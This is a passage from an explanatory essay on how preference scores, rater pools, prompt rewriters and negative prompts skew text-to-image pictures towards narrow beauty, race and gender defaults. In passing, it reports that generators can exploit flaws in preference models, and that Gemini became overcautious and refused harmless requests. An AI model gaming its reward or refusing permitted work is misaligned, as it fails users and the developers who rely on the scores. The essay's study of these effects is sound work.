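With an even start and a weight of 1, the generator reproduces the raters' split. If the captions had already pushed A to 70 per cent, the same weight gives 78 per cent, more than both the starting share and the share of raters who like A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even when the scores represent the raters perfectly, because the penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, including its skew. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice disappears, "preference collapse". Without any penalty, a majority of 51 to 49 is enough to cause it.

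Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in this example would return the 60/40 split from any starting point. When they tried a version of this term on two language models, the distance between the models' outputs and the preferences in the scores fell by 29 and 41 per cent. The usual penalty only works against the collapse, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that developers have to tune it carefully.

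The 98 per cent figure comes from the end of training, and developers can stop earlier. They can also skip the preference model and train the generator directly on the pairs of pictures, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a more stable way to reach the same goal. Direct training removes one source of error, since a generator can learn to exploit flaws in a preference model, but it still relies on the same people's choices.

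### The raters behind HPSv3

HPSv3, the preference model built by Ma and colleagues, is unusually well documented. The team collected 1.17 million comparisons covering 1.08 million pictures, including about 58,000 real photographs. It selected the photographs with its own aesthetic predictor because it thought LAION's predictor favoured oil paintings.

About 56 per cent of the raters were women and 89 per cent were between 18 and 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues see the age profile as an advantage because it suits the tastes of "fashion-conscious consumers". The profile doesn't include the raters' countries or ethnic backgrounds, which would matter at least as much for a word like "beautiful".

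To qualify, a rater had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Raters were instructed to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics along with the match to the text ("do not only consider the text and image correlation"). A picture could therefore win even if it followed the prompt less closely.

Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs that scored above 95 per cent on its measure of agreement. The measure isn't simply the share of raters who agreed, since one pair on which eight of nine agreed scored 98 per cent. But a pair that split 60 to 40 would almost certainly be excluded, so the preference model isn't trained on the evidence that people disagree about looks A and B. It scores both by extending what it learned from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, so the gap between their scores might be well above or below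 0.41.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that unconventional tastes would show up in the disagreements that the team threw away. That is a fair criticism, but the filter also removes careless clicks, and only about 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs used in training came through it. The rest came from older collections and from choices made by Midjourney users. The raters for one of those collections were ordinary annotators without special expertise, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which introduced it.

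### Attractive faces win comparisons

A rater may choose a picture because they like the face in it, even when the other picture is just as well made. The preference model would then learn to score pictures of attractive faces higher. Mannering and colleagues tested whether raters choose this way in a study of 47 people recruited online.

Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four and rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two of the four in each set were real photographs of celebrities. They could then compare these two photographs, which should differ little in technical quality.

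The instructions told some participants to rank the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "your aesthetic preference". Under both wordings, participants tended to give a higher rank to the real face they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for quality and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), so asking about quality reduces the effect of attractiveness but doesn't remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

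The researchers then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Every picture team started at 1,500 points, and the researchers averaged the results of 10,000 runs.

| Match-up | Attractiveness, real | Attractiveness, generated | Elo, real | Elo, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones | 34.1 | 67.9 | 1,438 | 1,562 |
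| More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | 63.5 | 53.7 | 1,506 | 1,494 |

Attractive generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by 124 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. When the real photographs were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 Elo points. Part of this difference arises because the gap in attractiveness was 33.8 points in the first comparison and 9.8 in the second. If every point of attractiveness adds the same amount to the Elo score, both results fit a gain of about 3.1 Elo points per point of attractiveness, plus a lead of about 19 for generated pictures regardless of looks. Attractiveness would then account for roughly 105 of the 124 Elo points.

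Mannering and colleagues built these match-ups to produce large differences and present the results as a sign that leaderboards are vulnerable. The size of the error in real leaderboards is unknown, and most prompts on them don't ask for a close-up of a face.

The researchers also tested whether preference models had learned the same tendency. They took 100 celebrity photographs and used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, including "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They then used the preference models to score the resulting 16,000 pictures against the caption "a photo of a face".

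| Preference model | Correlation of score with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

"Attractive" was the strongest correlate for four of the five preference models, though only narrowly for MPS. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP or the LAION predictor, which Mannering and colleagues used as controls because neither learned from choices between pictures. Several of the preference models started out as CLIP, so the link with "attractive" seems to have come from training on those choices. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters had instructions that stressed the match to the text, fidelity and harmlessness. Those instructions may explain its weaker link, but ImageReward also differs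 from the other models in other ways.

Software that makes a face more "attractive" may also smooth the skin or improve the lighting, so the researchers checked HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs that people had labelled for attractiveness. In both, its scores had a clear but modest correlation of 0.35 with the labels, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

Finally, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score higher on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator to score higher on PickScore. As training went on, the faces from both generators became younger and more often female, and a program that predicts attractiveness rated them higher. The small generator also often turned non-white faces into white ones.

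### Requests that the score overrides

A user who types "an unattractive face" has stated a preference, so a good score should be higher for pictures that match it. Mannering and colleagues used noise optimisation to test whether scores do this. The method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from until the picture scores higher. This shows how optimising for a score changes pictures, but it differs from training, and most users never encounter it.

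Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α initially produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimization for a higher HPSv2.1 score, the average rose to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input and is supposed to reward pictures that match it, but its bias towards attractive faces was stronger.

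Guo and colleagues found similar conflicts in pictures of all kinds. They used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that they asked for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Each generator then made one picture from each version of the caption. To judge which picture better fitted the rewritten caption, they used a large vision-language model whose choices agreed well with those of human judges.

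When given the rewritten prompt and both pictures, BLIP, which was trained only to match pictures with text, picked the right picture 96.5 per cent of the time. PickScore was right 85.1 per cent of the time, HPSv2.1 56.5 per cent and HPSv3 38.1 per cent, which is worse than chance. HPSv3 often gave the higher score to the attractive picture that didn't match the prompt. BLIP is a much simpler model, so the difficulty of the prompts is unlikely to explain the other models' lower accuracy.

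The effect on generators was less uniform. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux model that developers trained to score well on HPSv2.1 and on a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. In about 64 per cent of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. Playground, a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained to make attractive pictures, also followed the rewritten prompts less often than its base model. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore made prettier pictures than its base model, but its success rate was not reliably lower.

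Flux Krea's developers also used preference training, but they trained the model towards their own taste, and it followed the rewritten prompts better than any other Flux version. Google's Nano Banana changed its pictures the most when the prompt asked for something unpretty. A model can therefore make polished pictures by default and still make ugly ones on request. But Krea's developers started from a rawer version of Flux, which may explain the model's success as much as their choice of taste does.

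In the experiment on emotions, Guo and colleagues edited happy pictures to show anger, fear or sadness and kept everything else as similar as possible. When the prompt named the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the correct picture in 19 per cent of cases for anger, 32 per cent for fear and 44 per cent for sadness. BLIP chose correctly in 79 to 96 per cent of cases. DanceFlux also had trouble generating negative emotions. BLIP rated DanceFlux's happy faces at 0.61 for showing the right emotion, but its angry faces at only 0.27. Angry faces from the version DanceFlux was trained from scored 0.51.

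HPSv3 also gave lower scores to real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. Guo and colleagues compared 2,928 of them with clean generated pictures of the same subjects, using prompts that specified the blur or grain. The clean pictures still scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15 on which Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction, because the developers set out to reward pictures that most people like. They object to letting that taste override what a user explicitly requested. The conflict is harder to see with the word "beautiful", because the user did ask for something attractive. The score then determines what counts as attractive, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

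### Race, gender and nudity

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used noise optimisation to test whether raising a picture's score also changes who is in it. They first searched for starting noise that would produce a particular kind of person, such as an Asian female doctor from the prompt "A photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the score and checked the doctor's apparent race again. They classified the pictures by using CLIP to compare them with portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender.

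With HPS, an earlier model in the same family as HPSv3, 89.2 per cent of the pictures that had not shown a white person showed one afterwards, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. Pictures that had shown a white person from the start nearly always still did.

Whether the score is raised or lowered seems to affect who appears in the pictures. When the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score, the pictures largely kept showing people who were not white, and with HPS and ImageReward more of them came to show Black people. This partly answers the objection that the researchers had forced the generator into an unusual starting point and any change would have pulled it back to its default. Still, the generator's defaults may have made the shift towards white faces easier.

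The changes in gender depended on the preference model and the prompt. Optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39 per cent of female subjects male. Mannering and colleagues, however, found that optimising faces for HPSv2.1 turned 61 men into women and only three women into men. The prompts in the first test included occupations such as doctor, while those in the second were only for faces. A developer who switches preference models could therefore reverse a skew without noticing.

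Some pictures also became more sexual, though nothing in the prompts called for it. For prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a filter flagged as not safe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

To look for the cause, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". This looks more like a general preference for pictures of white people than a link between white people and praise. ImageReward gave narrow eyes lower scores in the face-editing experiment, which may partly explain its low scores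 for Asian people, but nobody has tested this.

VQAScore, which uses an image-reading model to check whether the picture shows what the text describes, instead ranked white people highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones. An evaluative word can therefore change which group a score favours, depending on how the score works.

Occupations produced the largest gender differences. The scores tended to favour men in jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women in jobs that mostly women do. Men also scored higher in many jobs with a female majority, but women did not score higher in jobs with a male majority.

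### Changing skin tone alone

The matched pictures also differed in small ways such as earrings, facial hair and background. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tried to avoid this by editing one feature within a single picture. The study made only the skin lighter or darker, in six steps, in 210 real photographs of faces and 54 AI-generated faces. Four models scored the results: the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

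On photographs of real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores to versions close to the original, and scores fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity, and supports that reading by showing that changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by about as much. Both models seem to have lowered their scores because the photograph had been altered, regardless of skin colour.

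On generated faces, by contrast, the LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin. When Xu had it choose the best of four versions of a face, the selected skin was 26 degrees darker on a standard scale, about one step in a common six-step classification of skin types. On real faces the shift was 0.2 degrees, indistinguishable from zero. An audit that used only generated faces would have found a large bias that did not carry over to photographs.

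This weakens the case that preference models reward light skin as such. It also makes the rankings by Abdel Magid and colleagues a less certain guide to real photographs, because their matched pictures were synthetic. But it doesn't account for the shift towards white faces. Race in a picture involves hair and facial features as well as skin, and Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute the earlier findings. The fidelity pattern was also unclear in ImageReward and HPSv2, the two models in Xu's audit from the families with the strongest shifts towards white faces. On generated faces, HPSv2 even selected darker skin, so something other than skin lightness probably drives those shifts.

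Skews in how a model scores generated pictures are worth taking seriously even if they vanish on photographs, because the pictures scored in preference training come from the generator. A quirk in how the generator draws darker skin can therefore affect training, although it would tell us little about how the model scores photographs of real people.

The findings on attractiveness hold up better. A penalty for tampering would lower scores whether an edit made a face more or less attractive, so it can't easily produce the steady rise that Mannering and colleagues found. They also had evidence from unedited photographs and human raters. Xu did not test attractiveness or HPSv3, and the attempt to test body width failed because stretching a picture visibly distorted it, which lowered the score. The low scores for chubby faces therefore still lack a clean test. Editing skin tone also can't test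 Guo and colleagues' results on ignored prompts and the increase in nudity.

### Correcting the scores

Developers can change the scores without collecting new comparisons. Mannering and colleagues estimated how much each score depended on predicted attractiveness, then removed most of that dependence while otherwise changing the score as little as possible. They tested this on 50,000 faces from five generators. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all the models tested, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from about zero to 0.11 afterwards.

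The correction depends on a program that predicts attractiveness. The program learned from two collections of photographs that different groups of people had rated, and it has those raters' biases. Mannering and colleagues intend the correction for prompts that don't mention looks. For "a beautiful woman", the score has to reflect attractiveness, and removing the average rater's taste would leave the developer to decide whose taste to use.

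## What changes when the prompt is rewritten or made more specific

Captions, filters and raters set a model's standard for "beautiful" before anyone types "a beautiful woman". The prompt is the last point at which someone can specify a different one. Users can add detail or list what they don't want, and companies can rewrite the prompt or add instructions that users never see.

### What a rewriter adds to "an accountant"

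*Aligned but Stereotypical?* used a language model to expand the names of occupations into long descriptions. For "an accountant", the model added a tailored suit, a crisp white shirt, a tasteful tie, warm office lighting and a view of a city skyline. It didn't specify the accountant's sex or age, but it did for other occupations. It described "an agricultural scientist" as a middle-aged man with a trimmed beard and glasses, and "a credit analyst" as a woman in her late twenties in a sleek black suit.

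These expansions describe the accountant, the actuary and the aerospace engineer as wearing "professional attire", though the original prompts named only their jobs. A rewriter can therefore add an evaluative word to a prompt that had none, and how that word is depicted then depends on the image model.

The researchers wrote four prompts for each of 256 occupations: the bare occupation, a version with one demographic trait, a version with a trait and an activity, and a long expansion. Eight image models generated ten pictures per prompt. A model that reads images then classified the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people, and the researchers ignored any trait the prompt specified. Their bias score is 0 when the pictures are evenly split between categories and rises towards 1 as the split becomes more uneven.

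The expanded prompts scored higher than the bare occupations in all six models for which the paper gives a full breakdown. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.86. The image model didn't change, so the longer text must account for the difference. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because ten pictures from a text that mentions "his weathered face" will nearly all show a man. A system that wrote a new expansion for every picture might lose less variety.

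Four of the eight models process prompts with a large language model, which is usually given a standing instruction from the developer, called a system prompt. These four had higher average bias scores than the others, but they also differ in training data and design. With a different judge, FLUX.1 Kontext, one of the older-style models, scored 0.886, higher than the 0.859 for SANA 1.5, which has a system prompt.

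Removing the system prompt from a single model is a better test, and it lowered the average bias score only slightly, from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5. Most of the skew must therefore come from somewhere else. Qwen-Image's system prompt only asks for details such as colour, shape, size and texture, and doesn't mention people.

The paper's proposed fix, FairPro, replaces the standard system prompt with one written for each request. The language model identifies stereotypes the user's prompt might trigger, then writes an instruction to avoid them without changing anything the user specified. This lowered the average score to 0.844 in Qwen-Image and 0.790 in SANA 1.5. On bare occupations, a fixed instruction to be fair made both models slightly worse, so tailoring the instruction to each prompt seems to matter. Even with FairPro, the pictures remained far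 from an even split, and ages hardly changed. FairPro added about 5 per cent to the running time of Qwen-Image and 23 per cent to that of SANA 1.5.

Commercial rewriters make similar additions. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Imagen turned "a couple" into a man in a linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children.

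To test whether such text changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriter. Kangaroos and outback scenery became distinctive features of the pictures for Australia only when the prompts were rewritten. India was a partial exception, because the models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too.

Adding a single word to a prompt can also put people in unsuitable clothes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined pictures of people doing various activities. The word "traditional" appeared in 23.2 per cent of the rewritten prompts for pictures labelled "impractical", but in only 4.7 per cent of those for the other pictures.

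### Hidden instructions to show a range of people

Developers can also rewrite prompts to make pictures more varied. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a simple version in which GPT-4 checks whether the prompt specifies the person's race and gender, picks any missing ones at random, and adds them before the image model receives the prompt. "A doctor" might become an Asian woman doctor on one run and a Black male doctor on the next.

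Users usually can't see these additions. In spring 2024, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch tested three image generators with the names of German candidates for the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that DALL-E 3 turned a German sentence about Hannah Neumann giving a speech into an English one about "a blonde female politician". It also added two women and two men, each with a different stated ethnicity, to a seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with staff. Programmers could read the rewritten prompts through OpenAI's API, but people using the regular interface could not.

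Urman and colleagues describe the same divide in 2026. At least one company, xAI, now discloses less than it used to, since its system began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt around March 2026.

The additions may depend on where the user is. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, Adobe Firefly adapted its pictures of a presidential candidate to the user's country. For users in Spain, it drew Spanish flags, although Spain is a monarchy and has no presidential elections.

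The best-known failure involved Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, within about three weeks of gaining the ability to draw people, Gemini produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused the feature after many complaints, some from Elon Musk, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

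In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google promised extensive testing before turning the generation of images of people back on.

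Raghavan didn't say whether "tuning" meant extra words in the prompt, further training or both. The popular account, in which Gemini secretly added diversity terms to each request, is plausible, but Google's post doesn't confirm it.

Google's newer models draw people again, but still return no image for some prompts. When Dai and colleagues sent Nano Banana 2 their 1,831 scenes without naming the stereotypical attribute, it produced no picture for 21.2 per cent of the requests. Most of those failed requests were about race, religion or professions.

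In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such instructions reduce historical accuracy. They listed 756 groups of participants in historical events and used Wikipedia to establish each group's race or gender. They generated pictures from prompts with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". For race, one of their accuracy measures was the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly included or left out.

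When the prompt included an instruction to show variety, historical accuracy fell from 64.9 to 56.6 per cent in DALL-E 3 and from 63.7 to 58.6 per cent in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Both models were often wrong even without the instruction. Accuracy in DALL-E 3 rose to about 69 per cent when a language model first looked up who had taken part in the event and added the facts to the prompt. Developers can therefore ask for variety without losing historical accuracy, provided that the system checks the facts first.

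Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), four language models rewrote 14 prompts about jobs, and an image model drew four pictures for each. With the original prompts, eight sets contained no women and four contained no men. After Claude's rewrites, every set included the under-represented gender, while one set still lacked it after ChatGPT's rewrites and seven lacked it after Llama's. Claude and ChatGPT tended to describe visible details rather than just add the word "diverse".

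The instruction to a rewriter also has to name the stereotype to avoid. Dai and colleagues asked a language model to make "A mover helping with relocation" less stereotypical, and it produced "a professional mover" in work clothes. When they told it that the stereotypical mover is a man, it added "regardless of gender".

The resulting pictures received a combined score out of 100 for showing less of the stereotype while still matching the scene. Rewriting the prompt without the hint lowered the score by 0.8 points, and rewriting it with the hint raised the score by 8.6. However, the same model wrote the prompts and judged the pictures. A different judge also found less stereotyping with the hint, but no reliable gain in the combined score.

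Some rewrites add far more than variety. In an example from *KG-FairDiff* (2026), the original prompt was for a close-up of smiling doctors. The rewrite added a Singaporean surgeon, an American doctor who uses sign language, and an instruction to represent various socioeconomic backgrounds, which would be hard to see in a close-up.

### Negative prompts

Many image tools have a second text box for things the picture should not contain. This is useful because image models handle negation badly. If a user asks in the main prompt for something that isn't scary, the model will typically draw something scary anyway, according to *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024).

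The box works through guidance. The negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt that guidance normally compares with the user's, so the sampler moves away from whatever the negative prompt describes. In the ideal formula, p(x | n) takes the place of p(x), where n is the negative prompt:

p_w(x | c, n) ∝ p(x | n) · [p(x | c) / p(x | n)]^w

Suppose visible wrinkles appear in 30 per cent of all pictures, in 30 per cent of those captioned "woman" and in 60 per cent of those captioned "ugly". Ordinary guidance would leave wrinkles at 30 per cent for the prompt "woman". With "ugly" as the negative prompt and w = 3, pictures with wrinkles get a weight of 0.6 × (0.3 / 0.6)³ = 0.075, and pictures without them get 0.4 × (0.7 / 0.4)³ = 2.144. Only about 3 per cent of the women would then have wrinkles, although the user never mentioned age or skin.

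The numbers are invented, but the example shows why "ugly" is a risky word to exclude. Like "beautiful", it depends on a standard, which the model again takes from its training data. Similarly, a user may exclude "deformed" to avoid hands with six fingers, but this could also remove scars and limb differences that real people have.

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* that developers spread narrow beauty standards through negative prompting, which erases features that don't match the developers' idea of beauty. But *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) reports that negative prompts often improve image quality and that practitioners consider "ugly" a good general-purpose negative prompt.

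Negative prompts can be awkward to use, though. In one of that paper's examples, a user who wants a cat and a dog has to try several negative prompts before noticing that the model keeps drawing brown objects, and then adds "brown" to the list. A list that works with one set of starting noise may fail with another. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) reports that a negative prompt that takes effect too early can distort the structure of the picture, and recommends applying it midway through the process.

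### Is naming a feature enough to get it?

The most obvious way to avoid an unwanted default is to ask for something else. IMPLICIT-Bench, the test by Dai and colleagues, measures how well this works. Each scene has three prompts: one that leaves an attribute open, one that requests the stereotype and one that requests its opposite. For the mover, these were "a mover", "a man mover" and "a woman mover". Qwen-Image generated three pictures for each prompt, and an image-reading model classified each picture by the attribute it showed.

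When the prompt left the attribute open, 52.5 per cent of the pictures showed the stereotype and 5.4 per cent showed the opposite. When the prompt asked for the stereotype, 72.0 per cent of the pictures showed it, and when it asked for the opposite, 48.1 per cent did. Asking for the opposite therefore made it about nine times as common, but still failed more than half the time. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

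The gap between the two kinds of request depends on how strong the default was.

| Open-prompt pictures that showed the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | About 38% | About 38% |
| One or two of three | 80.9% | About 53% |
| All three | 97.3% | About 54% |

When the default is strong, asking for the stereotype almost always produces it. Asking for the opposite succeeds no less often than when the default is weak, but the failures look different. When all three open-prompt pictures had shown the stereotype, 31.0 per cent of the pictures for the opposite request showed it too. When none had, 2.8 per cent did, and most failures showed neither attribute.

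The judge may have wrongly marked some of those images as failures, because attributes such as nationality are hard to recognise in a picture. This probably explains part of the low success rate in the top row of the table, but it doesn't explain the gap in the bottom row, where the judge easily recognised the stereotype. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern even more strongly, with a gap of 58.6 points where its own defaults were strongest.

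The benchmark includes only skewed scenes, so ordinary requests should fail less often. Few of the scenes involve looks. The closest evidence on beauty is that optimising for a preference score can override a request for an unattractive face.

Specifying one feature in a prompt leaves the others to the model's defaults, and may even make them more uniform. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair. A user who specifies gender to avoid the default may therefore have to specify ethnicity, hair and age as well.

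Describing a role without naming it can also change who appears. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) compared prompts that named an occupation, such as "portrait of a doctor", with descriptions such as "someone who helps people in hospital". The person's gender changed for 15 of 67 occupations. In 13 of those, including architect, baker and firefighter, a man became a woman, and a split this uneven is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). But some of the change may reflect a different job, because the two prompts don't always mean the same thing. Someone who helps people in hospital could well be a nurse.

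### Do people prefer the corrected pictures?

A less stereotyped picture may not be the one the user wanted. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested 100 prompts on DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. The prompts covered nationalities, occupations and adjectives, including "beautiful", "smart" and "rude". GPT-4o checked the pictures for a list of possible stereotypes about, for example, clothing, age or background, and the researchers calculated the share of listed stereotypes it found. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes.

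The share fell by 61 per cent for nationalities, 69 per cent for occupations and 51 per cent for adjectives. For "a beautiful person", the original pictures mostly showed white women, and the new ones were more racially diverse. Other defaults remained after the rewriting. Pictures for "furious" still showed only men, and pictures for "a dietitian" still showed only women, now in more public settings.

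GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and scored the results, so how it classifies stereotypes affected both steps. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with its labels about 88 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent of the time for pictures made from the original adjective prompts.

The rewrites also introduced their own standard. "A Bangladeshi person" became a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. This avoids the markets and villages of the original pictures, but it makes smart clothes and a city setting the respectable way to look Bangladeshi. Some rewrites produced a group of people to signal diversity when the user had asked for one person. For "a felon", the new pictures no longer seemed to match the request.

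The researchers then showed original and corrected pictures to 17 people in the United States, who made 153 comparisons. The participants preferred the corrected pictures in 72 comparisons (47 per cent) and the originals in 66 (43 per cent), and were undecided in the rest. With so few people, the difference is too small to show which set is preferred. Many said they valued diversity, but they also liked pictures that matched what they already had in mind. One participant first said that the original pictures of "a beautiful person" fitted their expectations, then preferred the more varied set after seeing it. People may not know which standard they want until they see an alternative, which is a reason to offer several pictures rather than one supposedly neutral version.

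Each of these changes has drawbacks. Automatic rewriting saves typing, but it settles details the user may have wanted to leave open. Instructions to show a range of people can make images less accurate when the prompt has a factual answer. Negative prompts take trial and error. A detailed prompt takes effort and can still fail when it goes against a strong default.

Developers could give users back some control with little extra work by showing them the rewritten prompt, which already exists as text, and letting them edit it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes a system that also gives the user influence over the mix of people. The user sets the scope, a language model suggests what share of the pictures each group should have, and the system records its sources and confidence level. This suits "a doctor", because there are figures on who works as one, but someone would still have to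 choose the shares for "a beautiful person".

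## What models draw when asked for beautiful or ugly people

To measure how the word "beautiful" changes a model's pictures, an audit also needs pictures from the same prompt without the word. Several audits of beauty words lack this comparison, and others test related words such as "attractive", "unpleasant" or "hooked nose". These audits still show a good deal about age, skin and character, but some of their most striking figures mainly reflect what the models draw by default.

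### Early audits

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures from the prompt "A photo of the face of an attractive person". They judged the faces to be close to a "White ideal", meaning blue eyes, pale skin or long, straight hair. People also use "exotic" as a compliment, but a prompt for an exotic person produced people with darker skin, Afro-textured hair and non-European adornment.

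The team interpreted the pictures instead of counting features because it wanted striking examples that would alert people to the problem. It therefore didn't report how many of the "attractive" faces were light-skinned, or how many were for a plain "person" as a comparison. In Fraser and colleagues' audit from the same year, Stable Diffusion tended to draw lighter skin even for the plain prompt, so part of the "White ideal" probably came from the model's default. That version is long out of date, but Barve and colleagues still got mostly white women for "a beautiful person" from three newer systems in 2025.

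In 2024 the Washington Post asked three image generators for pictures of women with different looks. According to The Persistent, an online publication, the "ugly" women fell largely into two groups. Some would strike most people as beautiful but had slightly messy hair, and others had grotesque faces with hollow cheeks and wide-set eyes. A few were simply old and unkempt. Plain, ordinary-looking women seem to have been rare.

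### How narrow the default body is

In *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026) describe a University of Toronto study in which their team generated 300 pictures of athletes and non-athletes with Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. The team coded each picture for age, body fat, muscularity, clothing, exposed skin, visible disability and signs of facial attractiveness, such as clear skin and symmetrical features.

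University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports that the prompts for non-athletes asked only for "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" or of a male. None of the 120 pictures showed a woman over 40, a bald man or a visibly disabled person. More than 90 per cent showed people with neat, shiny hair, unblemished skin and symmetrical features. Thibodeau and colleagues report that all the women were young and 87.5 per cent were thin, while 93.3 per cent of the men were young and 68.4 per cent were lean.

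These prompts contain no beauty word, so the study can't measure the effect of one, but it does allow a comparison for the word "athlete". *The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, which covers 48 pictures from the same three systems, found high muscularity in 37.5 per cent of the non-athletes and 91.7 per cent of the athletes. Nearly all the non-athletes were already lean, so the share with low body fat rose only from 95.6 to 100 per cent, which is within the range of chance. Adding "beautiful" might also change little if the model already draws an idealised body without it.

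The word "athlete" also changed who appeared. When the prompt left the sex open, 90 per cent of the pictures showed a male body, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body*. The published accounts don't name the versions of the three systems, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to current versions.

### What "ugliness" adds

*Draw an Ugly Person* comes closer to isolating the effect of a single word. Its four researchers, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, asked ChatGPT 12 times for 15 values or characteristics associated with "ugly", and kept the 13 words that came up most often. Most of these words, such as "arrogant", "cruel" and "dishonest", describe character, and only a few, such as "asymmetrical", describe looks.

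In April 2025, the researchers wrote three prompts for each word. For "arrogant", the first asked for an arrogant person, the second asked for a humble person, and the third repeated the first but began "Within the context of ugliness (however you define it)". ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini each made four pictures per prompt, 624 in all. The difference between the pictures from the first and third prompts approximately shows the effect of the word "ugliness".

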